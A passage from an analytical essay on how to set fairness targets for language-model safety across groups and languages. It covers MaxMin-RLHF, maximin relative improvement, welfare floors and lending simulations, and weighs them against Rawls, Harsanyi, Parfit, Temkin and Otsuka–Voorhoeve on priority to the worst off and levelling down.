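With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority gained about 15 points over the most lopsided pooled training, and the majority lost nothing. Each figure has a standard error of about 7 points because there were only 50 test prompts, but the minority also gained about 10 points on each of the other two datasets. The raters were simulated and had sharply different tastes. Real groups would be harder to separate because their members disagree among themselves.

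A deeper problem is that the method compares rewards between groups. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model may change which group has the lowest reward, but it doesn't change the model's predictions of raters' choices, because those depend only on the difference between two rewards. Preference data alone therefore can't show who is worst off, so a developer using maximin also needs a common baseline for all groups.

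### Measuring each group against its own potential

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, measure each group from a baseline, such as a very simple model, and ask how much of the possible improvement the group receives:

relative improvement = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

A group scores 0% if it gets its baseline result and 100% if it gets the best result any model of that class could give it. The developer then picks the model whose lowest-scoring group has the highest score.

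Han and colleagues tested maximin relative improvement on predictions of income from US census data. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. An older method, minimax regret, minimises the largest gap between any group's error and the lowest error achievable for that group. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, meaning that predictions for white workers became worse than the baseline. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

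No group can fall below its baseline under this rule, provided the baseline model is an option. Choosing the baseline would give every group 0%, so the model with the best minimum must give every group at least 0%. Unequal potential for improvement also seems common. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor, the possible improvement differed between groups by more than a factor of two in 26% of cases and was roughly equal in only 27%.

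These were simple linear models, and applying the idea to language models raises two difficulties, the first of which is moral. Suppose safety training could lower the unsafe response rate from 40% to 10% in Swahili and from 20% to 2% in English. A model with rates of 16% and 11% has achieved 80% of the possible improvement in Swahili and 50% in English. By this measure, English speakers are the worst-served group, although Swahili speakers still get unsafe answers more often. If Swahili's rate can't fall below 10% only because nobody has collected enough data, the measure treats the effect of that neglect as fixed.

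The second difficulty is finding the best achievable error, which training on one language alone may not reveal. In the single-language safety experiment described earlier, a model trained in English was safer in Latvian than one trained in Latvian. A developer who treated the Latvian-trained model's error as the best achievable would underestimate how safe a model could be for Latvian speakers.

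### Maximising total welfare with a limit on harm

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that combines the average rule with a minimum for each person. The method describes each answer by its features, and each person by how much they value each feature. The model's "impact" is how much of each feature its choices deliver. To calculate a person's welfare, the method multiplies the amount of each feature delivered by how much the person values it, then adds up the results. A welfare of zero means that the person does as well as they would under a model that picks between answers at random.

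Since welfare is a simple weighted sum of the impacts, finding the best model becomes a standard optimisation problem:

maximise Σ w·U, with U ≥ b for every person

Here U is a person's welfare, w is the person's weight and b is the minimum welfare, or floor. A very low floor gives the same result as the average rule. Raising everyone's floor as high as possible gives maximin, with ties broken in favour of the higher total. Each further rise in the floor reduces total welfare by at least as much as the one before, so the last steps towards maximin tend to reduce it the most.

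Suppose nine users each gain 1 point when a model answers in style X and lose 1 point when it answers in style Y, while a tenth loses 3 with X and gains 3 with Y. Always using X gives the highest total, 9 − 3 = 6, but leaves the tenth user at −3. Now suppose a floor is set on every user's average score. With a floor of −1, the model can use X in at most two thirds of its answers, and the total falls to 2. With a floor of zero, it must use each style half the time, and the total falls to zero. The floor works like extra weight on the tenth user's points. Counting those points three times would make the two styles equally good overall, so a mixture would do as well as either.

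The researchers tested the method on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Both maximising total welfare and ordinary RLHF left some of them with welfare below zero. With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level, but the higher the floor, the more average welfare fell. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people. Doing so made the model noticeably worse for everyone else, a kind of trade-off that is hidden under the average rule.

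Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF has the same effect on welfare as answering each question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice, so it isn't quite the average rule. When raters choose consistently, a mild preference counts as much as a strong one, so many people with a slight preference can outweigh a few who care a great deal.

The floors protect people's estimated welfare, and the estimates are rough. The model of each person's preferences predicted about 75% of the choices held back for testing. The data also recorded which answers people liked, and those may not be the answers that are safe for them. A developer who wants to limit harm to people in crisis would need scores that measure harm directly.

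### What group averages hide

The experiment set a floor for each person, whereas most fairness metrics compare groups. Hertweck and colleagues argue that this is a mismatch, because most theories of distributive justice concern individuals. (A partial exception is the philosopher John Rawls, who described the worst off by a representative member of a social class.)

Under the proposed repair, the developer first checks how closely the system follows the chosen rule for individuals. No real system will follow it perfectly, so the developer then checks whether the deviations fall more heavily on some groups than on others. On this view, group metrics test whether a system's failures are spread unfairly, and passing them doesn't prove that the system is just.

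Take the earlier case in which version B's weak language averages 80 but five of its 100 users score only 4. With a threshold of 75, the language passes, but the first step finds five people who are each 71 points short. Now suppose that 18 of the 900 users in the strong language score 55, which leaves each of them 20 points short. The second step compares the groups:

| | Weak language | Strong language |
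|---|---|---|
| Users below the threshold | 5% | 2% |
| Average shortfall per user | 3.55 | 0.40 |

The weak language has more failures, and they are more serious, although its average passed the test.

The second step needs its own rule, and a bad choice brings back the old problems. If the developer requires equal shortfalls, the model can meet the requirement by failing more people in the language it handles better. Applying maximin to the groups' shortfalls would not reward that. The first step is hard to carry out with ordinary safety tests because their prompts aren't tied to particular people. One way to approximate it is to score the same answer for users in different circumstances, as Kempermann and colleagues did with their client profiles.

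### How the choice of rule plays out over time

All of these methods judge a model on the people it serves now, but its decisions can change those people's situation. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, published in November 2026, studied this for lending. They compared "egalitarian" fairness, which minimises the gap between two groups' rejection rates, with "Rawlsian" fairness, which minimises the higher of the two rates. These are the parity rule and maximin. (Chakraborty and colleagues use "egalitarian" for maximin, so the label alone is a poor guide.)

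The lender chooses a policy by minimising (1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness, where λ sets the importance of fairness. The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit data, in which Black applicants had lower scores on average. In the main simulation, a repaid loan earned the lender 1 unit and a default cost 5, so lending was profitable on average when the chance of repayment was above 5/6 (about 83%). Repaying raised an applicant's credit score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150, and being rejected lowered it by 50.

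Lending to an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying costs the lender an expected half a unit today. But the loan raises the applicant's score by an expected 0.75 × 75 − 0.25 × 150 ≈ 19 points, whereas a rejection lowers it by 50. The lender may therefore do better when the applicant returns if it approved the first loan.

Under Rawlsian fairness, this effect removed the apparent trade-off at low values of λ. For every λ below about 0.19, some higher value left both the lender and the worse-off group at least as well off after scores had changed, and one of them better off. At 0.19, the minimum score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the minimum for white applicants stayed the same.

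Egalitarian fairness also lowered the minimum credit score for Black applicants, but it raised the minimum for white applicants from about 600 to 700 when λ was near 0.4. White applicants made up 88% of the total, and the lender lost more by rejecting more of them than it gained by lending to more Black applicants. The lender's later loss was lowest when it ignored fairness.

Maximin did better than parity here because it never required the lender to reject more people from the better-off group. The simulation covered only one round of changes, and its results depend on how much a loan helps or harms the borrower. A chatbot's users respond in other ways, such as switching to English or giving up after a bad answer, so the lending figures are weak evidence of how large such effects would be.

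The researchers also found that a metric can improve because people have become worse off. In an extreme version of the simulation, scores could only fall, and the lender was judged by the accuracy of its decisions. Lending to more Black applicants led to more defaults, which lowered their scores. Later rejections were then more often correct, so the lender's accuracy rose while applicants' prospects declined. Safety scores could mislead in a similar way. If Thai speakers stop asking the medical questions that a model keeps refusing, its over-refusal rate will fall even though they are getting no better help.

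## Arguments for and against giving the worst off priority

Both the prioritarian rule and maximin favour the worst off, so a developer who adopts either one needs a reason to think that these people have a stronger claim. Parfit gives one such reason in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a 1991 lecture that starts from a case described by the philosopher Thomas Nagel.

### Nagel's two children

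Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get specialist treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. The first child would gain much more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel still thinks helping the second child is more urgent, although other considerations could outweigh that urgency.

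In a shorter version of the lecture, Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, puts rough figures on how well off each child would be.

| | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian would choose the suburb because total well-being is higher there. Anyone who chooses the city must think that a gain of one unit for the second child matters more than a gain of five for the first. The Atkinson formula from earlier favors the city once e exceeds about 1.9. Parfit gives no such number and doubts that differences in well-being are ever this precise.

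One defense of choosing the city is that inequality is bad in itself, and the gap between the children would be 10 in the city but 16 in the suburb. The other is that the second child is badly off, and helping people who are badly off matters more. Parfit separates the two by asking whether helping the second child would be just as urgent without a healthier sibling, since if it would, the gap can't be the reason. He suspects that Nagel would say yes, and calls the resulting principle the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

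In the Priority View, "worse off" means badly off in absolute terms. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a Bengali speaker who is badly off has the same claim to help whether or not English speakers are doing well. The Priority View therefore gives no reason to make English speakers worse off to narrow the gap. It also applies to people who have never heard of each other, while some egalitarian views cover only members of one community.

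The view doesn't specify how much priority to give the worst off. A large enough benefit to well-off people can outweigh a small one to badly off people, and Parfit says we can only use our judgment about what is large enough.

### Why the units matter

Helping people who are badly off often does more good per dollar. Fifty dollars means more to someone with no savings than to a millionaire, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A utilitarian who gives no priority to anyone would therefore still give the money to the poorer person. The Priority View is the separate claim that even when two people would benefit by the same amount, the benefit to the worse-off person matters more. Parfit calls this diminishing marginal moral importance.

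The first claim is a generalisation about people, and it has exceptions. Sometimes a resource does more good for someone already well off, and a utilitarian would then give it to that person. The second is a moral claim, so facts about who benefits more could not refute it. To keep the two claims separate, Parfit stipulates that each unit in the examples is an equal benefit, whoever receives it.

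Safety scores don't meet that condition. In the earlier example, moving from version A to version B lowers the scores of 900 people by 5 points each and raises the scores of 100 people by 20 points each. Suppose each of those 20 points prevents worse harm, and so does three times as much good as a point near the top of the scale. The gains are then worth 6,000 units and the losses 4,500, so even a utilitarian would choose B. Adjusting the scores to reflect how much good each point does is a separate judgment from giving the worst off priority. A developer who applies a high value of e to raw scores may be mixing the two up, and won't be able to tell a critic which one the result depends on.

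### Choosing without knowing one's place

Rawls reached a stronger conclusion with a different argument. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles free and rational people would accept for their society from a position of equality. To keep the choice fair, they choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about the world but not their own social position, talents or interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice, including utilitarian ones.

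Rawls argues that people who did not know their own place in society would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only under fair equality of opportunity, and only if those inequalities gave the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last requirement, called the difference principle, is maximin applied to a society.

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, finds two arguments in Rawls's book for why the people choosing would care so much about the bottom position. The first is that a person's whole life is at stake, so it is reasonable to be very cautious. The second is that they have no sound basis for estimating the probability of ending up in any given position, so they shouldn't rely on probabilities at all.

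Both arguments make the principle look like a rule for choice under uncertainty, and critics attacked it as one. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answered that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as such a rule are "two very different things", and set out to defend the first without relying on the second.

One of Rawls's 1974 reasons for the difference principle, which gives priority to the worst off, is that people should agree only to terms they could honour after learning their place in society. If the rule is to maximise the average, the least advantaged may have to accept even less so that people who already have more can gain. Under the difference principle, the better off give up some possible gains but still do better than the people at the bottom. Rawls also thinks this principle is easier to apply in public, because it requires less information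 about how much each person gains or loses.

### From a society to a product

Rawls proposed these principles for the "basic structure of society", meaning its main institutions and the way they distribute rights and opportunities. A chatbot isn't obviously one of these institutions. People are born into a legal system and can't easily leave it, but many can stop using a chatbot or switch to another.

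Scholars disagree about whether any private company belongs to the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024), some include only institutions that can legally coerce people, while others judge an institution by how profound its effects are. On the second account, the case for including an AI model gets stronger as schools, clinics and public offices come to depend on it.

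Even then, as Arrow points out, the principles are for choosing institutions, not for judging each allocation. A follower of Rawls might therefore apply them to the rules for AI companies as a whole, such as a law requiring safety tests in every official language, and let those rules govern individual releases. A developer who cites Rawls to support a maximin target needs to explain why the argument also applies to individual releases.

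### Harsanyi's objections

The economist John Harsanyi had used the same thought experiment before Rawls and reached the opposite result. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi supposes that a person choosing between two societies has an equal chance of being anyone in them. With n people, the chance of being each one is 1/n, so the person's expected well-being is:

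(1/n) × u₁ + (1/n) × u₂ + … + (1/n) × uₙ

That sum is the society's average well-being, so a rational person who wants the best prospects will choose the society with the highest average, as the average rule requires.

Harsanyi then argues that maximin is a bad guide to choice, because following it amounts to treating the worst outcome as almost certain. In his example, someone has a dull, badly paid job in New York and an offer of an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly there to take it. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, the person should stay, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

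The Chicago case doesn't settle the matter, because Rawls later separated the fairness standard from the rule for gambling. But Harsanyi also gives examples against the fairness standard itself. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover completely with the drug. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug. Harsanyi argues that the principle would also require paying for a hugely expensive treatment that very slightly helps one severely disabled person, even if many others had to go without higher education. Arrow raises a similar worry about medical procedures that keep people barely alive and reduce everyone else to poverty.

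Rawls defends giving the worst off priority by arguing that sacrificing one person's interests for a larger total treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that denying someone a resource they had no prior right to isn't using them, and that if it were, denying many people important benefits for the sake of a trivial benefit would be worse. Arrow agrees with Rawls that the talented should work for the benefit of others, but can't see how this avoids using the talented as means.

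Rawls responded directly to the medical examples by calling maximin "a macro not a micro principle", so it doesn't tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi calls this defence inept, because a whole country also has to decide whether scarce medical staff should first treat the patients who would benefit most or those with the least hope. It would also be strange if morality changed at a particular number of people. This reply is strong against a limit based on size alone, but weaker if Rawls means that basic institutions differ in kind from other choices, for example because people can't opt out of them.

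Rawls also said that the extreme cases wouldn't arise in practice. In the kind of society he has in mind, raising the prospects of the better off continuously raises those of the worst off, for instance by paying for training and encouraging better work. Arrow answers that policies that break this pattern are easy to find, such as cutting taxes on high incomes and welfare payments at the same time. And if everyone's well-being did rise together, maximin and the average rule would recommend the same policies. Something like this happened when self-distillation made a model safer in both Swahili and English.

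### The step from B to D

Under maximin, version D, with scores of 82 and 81, is better than version B, with 90 and 80. For someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 users, moving from B to D is a gamble with a 90% chance of losing 8 points and a 10% chance of gaining 1, an expected loss of 7.1 points. Even a cautious person would be unlikely to accept that gamble, and a formula from Arrow gives how cautious someone would have to be to accept it.

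Arrow points out that the average rule can already account for caution. Suppose a person values each outcome at −U^(−a), where U measures how well off they are and a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. As a grows without limit, someone with an equal chance of being anyone ends up following maximin, which is therefore the extreme case of Harsanyi's reasoning. The formula ranks outcomes the same way as the Atkinson formula with a equal to e − 1, so a person's caution behind the veil corresponds exactly to the strength of priority in the earlier tables.

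If the scores stand for U, choosing D over B requires an a of about 102. A person that cautious would prefer a guaranteed score of 81 to a coin toss between 80 and 100. Choosing B over A requires an a of only about 1.8. A person with that a would prefer the same coin toss to a guaranteed 88, but not to a guaranteed 89. Many sensible people are about that cautious with things that matter to them.

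Rawls's 1974 reasons also support B much better than D. A speaker of the weak language could reasonably object to version A, which leaves its speakers at 60 so that people already at 90 can reach 95. It is hard to see how the same person could find 80 unacceptable when the alternative is 81.

The macro defence doesn't help D either. If a language model is part of the basic structure, the difference principle may require D, but Harsanyi's objection to large sacrifices for tiny gains then applies in full. If the model isn't part of the basic structure, Rawls's argument gives the developer no reason to choose D. Overall, the arguments make a good case for moving from A to B but a poor one for going on to D.

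Both critics acknowledge that maximin has one practical advantage, which is that it requires only a ranking of who is worse off. To add up well-being, a developer has to know how much each group gains or loses, in units that mean the same for everyone. Harsanyi therefore accepts maximin as a useful approximation in some applied work, such as studies of income tax. A developer who can rank languages by how badly a model serves them but can't say how much each point is worth might also use it as an approximation, as long as someone checks for cases like D.

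### Risk to a single person

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, raise a different objection, which targets the Priority View itself. They accept that we should sometimes give a smaller benefit to a worse-off person instead of a larger one to someone better off, but they object that the Priority View applies the same reasoning to risks within one person's life.

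In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) sets out the objection with two strangers, Tom and Ted. Suppose Tom is very badly off, at level 10, and Ted is very well off, at level 80. We can raise either Tom to 20 or Ted to 91. Prioritarians would help Tom, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree.

Now suppose that only Tom is affected, and he is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. We have to choose between two actions in advance, and we can't ask him.

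| | If Tom is at 10 | If Tom is at 80 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | rises to 20 | stays at 80 | 5 |
| Second action | stays at 10 | rises to 91 | 5.5 |

The second action gives Tom better prospects, so a sensible person could choose it. But the Priority View favours the first, because the 10-point gain would come when Tom was worse off. According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, this treats Tom's two possible futures as if they belonged to different people. A possible gain can compensate Tom for a risk if he is the one who might gain, but not if the gain would go to Ted.

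Parfit replies by adding Ted back in. Suppose one man is at 10 and the other at 80, each is equally likely to be the badly-off one, and we can help either the badly-off man or the well-off man. Otsuka thinks we should help the badly-off man. But Tom still has an even chance of being at 10, and his prospects would still be better if we chose the larger benefit, which goes to the well-off man. Parfit asks why better prospects would justify leaving Tom at 10 when Ted isn't there if they don't justify it in this case.

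Otsuka answers that when there are two people, their claims compete, so the badly-off man can complain that we helped someone with a weaker claim. Parfit thinks Tom's complaint would be the same in both cases, namely that we could have helped him when he was badly off and didn't. They disagree about whether that complaint requires another person with a competing claim. People who think of fairness as a relation between persons will probably side with Otsuka, and those who think suffering is itself a reason to help will side with Parfit.

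Both sides accept that other reasons can matter. Otsuka and Voorhoeve set aside any inequality between Tom and the rest of the world, but accept that it might justify the first action after all. Parfit adds that people deciding for someone else should often be more cautious than that person would need to be. For example, it may be wrong for a doctor to take a gamble for an unconscious patient, even one the patient could reasonably have chosen, but the doctor should respect the wishes of a patient who is awake and prefers the gamble.

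Otsuka and Voorhoeve extend the point with a case about length of life. Jack can either live to 70 for certain or have a treatment that gives him an equal chance of living to 90 or to 60. Suppose the treatment is barely worth the risk for Jack. They argue that it would be wrong to split the same possible gain and loss between two people, so that Jack risks dying at 60 instead of 70 while Jill gets the chance of living to 90. A pure concern with outcomes can't explain why the gamble is acceptable for one person but wrong when the gain and loss fall on different people.

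Parfit answers that prioritarians can also care about people's prospects. In the first case, the gamble raises Jack's life expectancy from 70 to 75. In the second, it lowers Jack's life expectancy to 65 and raises Jill's to 80, so the person with worse prospects loses. Prioritarians who give extra weight to people with worse prospects can therefore reject the second gamble even if they accept the first. This answers the objection but makes the view less simple, because prioritarians must also decide how to balance bad prospects against bad outcomes.

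### Language gaps and crisis risks

This dispute matters more for some safety decisions than for others. If a developer makes a model better in English and worse in Bengali, some people gain and others lose. Better answers for an English speaker in Leeds do not compensate Nasrin, the surgeon in Dhaka from the earlier example. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would not object to giving the worse-off group extra weight in this case.

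A safeguard for people in a mental-health crisis can be closer to the case of Tom alone. Suppose a model becomes more careful with every question about medicine doses. A user loses some useful detail in ordinary weeks but gets protection in a crisis. If all users were equally likely to have a crisis, they would all face the same trade-off, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve's argument suggests that a developer should give a lot of weight to what they would choose for themselves.

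In reality, some people are much more likely to have a crisis than others, so part of the loss in performance falls on people who will never need the protection. The developer also can't ask most users in advance, and a person in crisis may be unable to choose. Parfit's point about caution on behalf of others therefore applies more to this example than to translation or cooking advice.

### Asking people behind the veil

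In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose when they don't know their position. They ran five studies, two of them preregistered, with 2,508 participants who were given a real stake in the outcome.

The task was a harvesting game, according to Google DeepMind (2023), where most of the team worked. Each player gathered wood in a separate field, and some fields had many more trees than others. One AI assistant could help the group, and participants chose the principle it would follow, either going where it would increase the total harvest most or helping the players who were worst off. Some participants knew which field they would have, and others had to choose before finding out.

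People behind the veil prioritised the worst off more often than people who knew their position, and were more likely to endorse that principle on later reflection. Weidinger and colleagues report that those behind the veil kept their choices even after they learned how the assistant would affect them and had a selfish reason to change them. The pattern appeared both in a written version of the game and in one that participants played.

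Greater concern for fairness explained the difference, while political views and attitudes to risk did not. This fits Rawls's 1974 claim that the case for maximin as a standard of fairness doesn't depend on a rule for gambling. It also means participants weren't behaving like the purely self-interested people in Harsanyi's argument. Not knowing their place seems to have made them think about what would be fair to everyone.

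The result is good evidence that people's support for helping the worst off doesn't come only from expecting to be among them. It is much weaker evidence for any particular rule, because participants had only two principles to choose from, and those who favoured modest priority, a guaranteed minimum or strict maximin would all have picked the same one. They could still disagree about B and D. To separate these views, an experiment would have to vary how much the group loses for each unit the worst-off player gains, and record when people stop accepting the loss.

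The experiment also differs greatly from choosing a safety target. Wood is a resource, so some participants may have helped the poorest player because they thought extra wood would help that player more. In *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (PsyPost, 2023), the researchers said they would like to see tests of other uses of AI and in a wider range of regions and cultures. The limited range of regions and cultures matters a lot for a target meant to serve speakers of Bengali or Swahili.

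If much better experiments found the same thing everywhere, they would help a company show that it had chosen its target by a fair procedure, and that many people could accept the target without knowing whether they would gain. But they wouldn't prove the target right. Parfit imagines someone who imposes a great burden on you to give small benefits to many better-off people, and who says you could rationally have agreed to this if you'd had an equal chance of being anyone. That isn't a good enough defence, because you can ask whether an act is wrong without asking what selfish people would choose if they didn't know who they would be.

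Parfit also thinks the equal-chance version of the veil is almost bound to favour the average rule, since utilitarianism is roughly self-interest made impartial. The disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi shows that the veil's results depend heavily on what its designer lets people know and how the designer expects them to reason.

### Does poor service make someone worse off?

All of these arguments concern how people's lives go. A low score in a language measures only a model's performance, so anyone applying the arguments to safety targets has to show how that score relates to people's lives.

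Parfit distinguishes three groups who might have priority: people whose lives as a whole are worse, people who are worse off at the time, and people with more urgent needs. These groups can contain different people. For example, treating a painful illness that mostly affects the rich meets a more urgent need than paying for seaside holidays for the poor, even though the poor are worse off in their lives as a whole. For the lecture, Parfit assumes that priority goes to people who are worse off. He sets aside the view that it goes to more urgent needs, which he considers different but not absurd.

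On the whole-life reading, a user's language is a crude guide to who is worst off, as Nasrin's case showed. A developer would do better to look directly for users whose lives are going badly.

The second reading fits users in crisis better, because someone with a good job and a loving family can still be in a terrible state tonight. Parfit notes that some prioritarians give weight both to how a person's life goes as a whole and to how the person is doing at the time. On their view, a crisis gives someone a claim to priority even if the rest of their life goes well.

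The choice between readings matters less when the harm is very serious. Under the Priority View, a benefit's weight depends on how badly off the person would be without it. In Parfit's example, two people will die at 40, and doctors can either let one live to 80 or let both live to 60. Both options add forty years, but prioritarians prefer the second because the years from 40 to 60 go to people who would otherwise have the shortest lives. If an answer in Swahili encourages a 20-year-old to take a fatal overdose, that person's whole life goes badly, however fortunate it was before. Preventing that answer therefore helps someone who would otherwise be among the worst off on all three readings.

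A slightly clumsy answer about tax forms doesn't have that effect. The Priority View therefore strongly supports a target that protects people from the gravest harms in every language, but gives much less support to one that raises the lowest general score regardless of what that score measures.

Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their share of "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which people need whatever they want from life. Access to a reliable AI model isn't on that list, though it could affect goods that are, for example if students need a model to get through school. Arrow shows that such a list is hard to keep short. A person with haemophilia who needed about $4,000 of treatment a year, at 1973 prices, was worse off than a healthy person with the same income. Adding health to the list would account for this, but someone would then have to judge how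 much health is worth how much money. A developer who added safe access to AI would likewise have to judge its worth against the other goods.

Nasrin may still have a complaint that doesn't depend on being badly off. Parfit describes a kind of egalitarian who thinks that if someone gives a good to some people, fairness may require giving it to everyone. On this view, the wrong is in how the distributor treats people, so a wealthy person can be wronged too. If a company sells the same subscription in Dhaka and London but tests its safeguards only in English, Nasrin can object to unequal treatment without claiming to have a worse life than anyone in London.

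English speakers might answer that nobody is responsible for their better service, since the web contains more English. But they did nothing to earn that advantage, and Parfit argues that people can't object on principle to sharing an advantage they got by luck. That alone doesn't show how the developer should share it, because a utilitarian could accept Parfit's argument and direct the effort wherever it would do the most good.

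## Making strong languages worse only to close the gap

If Nasrin complains that a company tests its safeguards in English but not in Bengali, the company could end the inequality by making its English answers just as unsafe. That would harm English speakers without helping her. In the earlier example, this is the change from version A, which scores 95 in the strong language and 60 in the weak one, to version C, which scores 60 in both. The parity rule ranks C first. Whether such a change has anything in its favour depends on why someone objects to inequality.

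### Parfit's objection in steps

Parfit calls people who think inequality is bad in itself telic egalitarians, from the Greek word for an end or goal. The levelling-down objection starts from their view:

1. Suppose it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, apart from effects such as envy or conflict.
2. Removing an inequality then makes the world better in at least one way, however it happens.
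3. Now suppose the better-off people suffer a misfortune that brings them down to everyone else's level, and nobody gains.
4. By step 2, the misfortune has made the world better in one way.
5. Many people find that absurd, so they reject step 1.

In Parfit's example, all children are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons could give one of the sighted twin's eyes to the other. Parfit is inclined to think the transplant would be justified, because the blind twin would gain so much. But a telic egalitarian also has to say that blinding the sighted twin, without helping the other, would be better in one way.

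An egalitarian can agree that it would be wrong to blind anyone, so the critic has to make the stronger claim that the resulting equality has nothing good about it. Parfit concludes that the objection has "great force" but is probably not decisive.

An egalitarian might reply that levelling down does help the people at the bottom, because inequality is bad for them. Parfit answers that a person's life would go no better if better-off people they had never heard of sank to their level. Likewise, a Bengali speaker who gets a dangerous answer about mixing two medicines is no safer if an English speaker gets one too.

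### Inequality as injustice

The levelling-down objection doesn't apply to everyone who cares about equality. Deontic egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, think inequality is unjust rather than bad in itself, so they object to how people have been treated, not to the gap itself. They can say that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down. The objection also doesn't apply to prioritarians, because they care how badly off people are, not how they compare with others.

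Parfit illustrates a drawback of the deontic view with a world whose two halves don't know about each other. Half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and the alternative is everyone at 140. Many people prefer the alternative, but a deontic egalitarian can't call it better on grounds of equality, because nobody caused the gap by acting wrongly.

Some deontic egalitarians want equal shares only as a safeguard against favouritism. If a distributor plainly tried to divide something equally and the procedure innocently failed, they see no reason to correct the result. On this view, a company that put the same effort into every language but ended up with a safer model in English would owe Bengali speakers nothing more. Someone who thinks the company owes them more needs a view about which results are better, such as the Priority View.

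O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that deontic egalitarians don't easily escape the levelling-down objection. It can be restated as the claim that it would be absurd to have any reason to bring about equality if doing so made everybody worse off, and anyone with a duty to promote equal shares seems to have such a reason. They could limit the duty to cases where somebody gains, but O'Neill thinks the view would then be egalitarian only in a weak sense. That may be right, but a developer can still follow a rule of raising the weaker languages where possible and never lowering a strong one only to close the gap, whether or not the rule counts as egalitarian.

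Rawls's position on levelling down is not entirely clear. Suppose two people are equally well off, and one could gain without any effect on the other. Parfit finds three answers in *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls prefers equality in one passage, treats the two outcomes as equally good in a diagram, and implies in a later passage that the gain is an improvement. Parfit takes the last to be Rawls's real view, because people behind the veil of ignorance would want to allow the gain in case they were the one who received it. On that reading, Rawls would rank version A above version C, as leximin does.

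### Can a change be worse if it is worse for nobody?

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces much of the objection's appeal to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can't be worse (or better) than another in any respect unless it is worse (or better) for someone in some respect. The same idea supports the economists' view that a change is an improvement if it helps some people and harms nobody. If the Slogan is true, equality that benefits nobody has no value, but Temkin argues that the Slogan is false.

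One counterexample, adapted from Parfit's earlier work, concerns future people. A generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If it waits, different children will be born. If it doesn't wait, the parents are better off, but their children have less than the later children would have had. These children would otherwise never have existed, so the policy isn't worse for them. Most people think this policy is worse than waiting, even though it is worse for nobody.

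A defender could limit the Slogan to cases in which the same people exist either way. Temkin's other main example is meant to defeat even this limited version. It compares two possible afterlives for the same people. Saints fare better than sinners in the first, and sinners fare better than saints in the second. Nobody fares worse in the second than in the first. Many people still think the second is worse in one way, because it rewards people in the wrong order. If they are right, an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone.

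The defender might answer that injustice is always bad for somebody, even if that person never notices. But then an egalitarian can say the same about inequality, in which case the Slogan no longer counts against equality.

Temkin suspects that people accept the Slogan because they don't distinguish what is good for a person from what makes an outcome good. Suppose Jean badly wants certain graves to be well tended and only mildly wants some suntan oil, and Liz could satisfy either wish with the same effort. Most people would say it is better to tend the graves, even though only the suntan oil would benefit Jean. So how good an outcome is may depend on more than how much it benefits people.

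Parfit is partly persuaded. He thinks the comparison between saints and sinners is too close to the point in dispute, so he drops the saints and asks whether it would be better if murderers fared worse, even if that benefited nobody. People who believe in deserved punishment will say yes. Parfit doesn't believe in it, because it seems to require a kind of free will that makes no sense. He doesn't think the lack of benefit to anyone is a sufficient reason to reject it. He concludes that the general principle is weaker than the levelling-down objection and can't be used to support it.

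Temkin has a good case against the Slogan as a universal rule, but it leaves open whether equality is one of the things that can matter without benefiting anyone. Someone who thinks the murderers should fare worse can point to what they did, but English speakers have done nothing to deserve dangerous answers. A defender of version C would still have to explain what is good about equal scores in particular.

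### Valuing equality without letting it win

Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can agree that levelling down is better in one way and still oppose it. Temkin, for example, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is. But this doesn't mean anyone should be blinded, because equality isn't all that matters.

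Parfit compares three outcomes to show how such a pluralist reasons.

| Outcome | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 199 | 200 | 199.5 |
| 3 | 101 | 200 | 150.5 |

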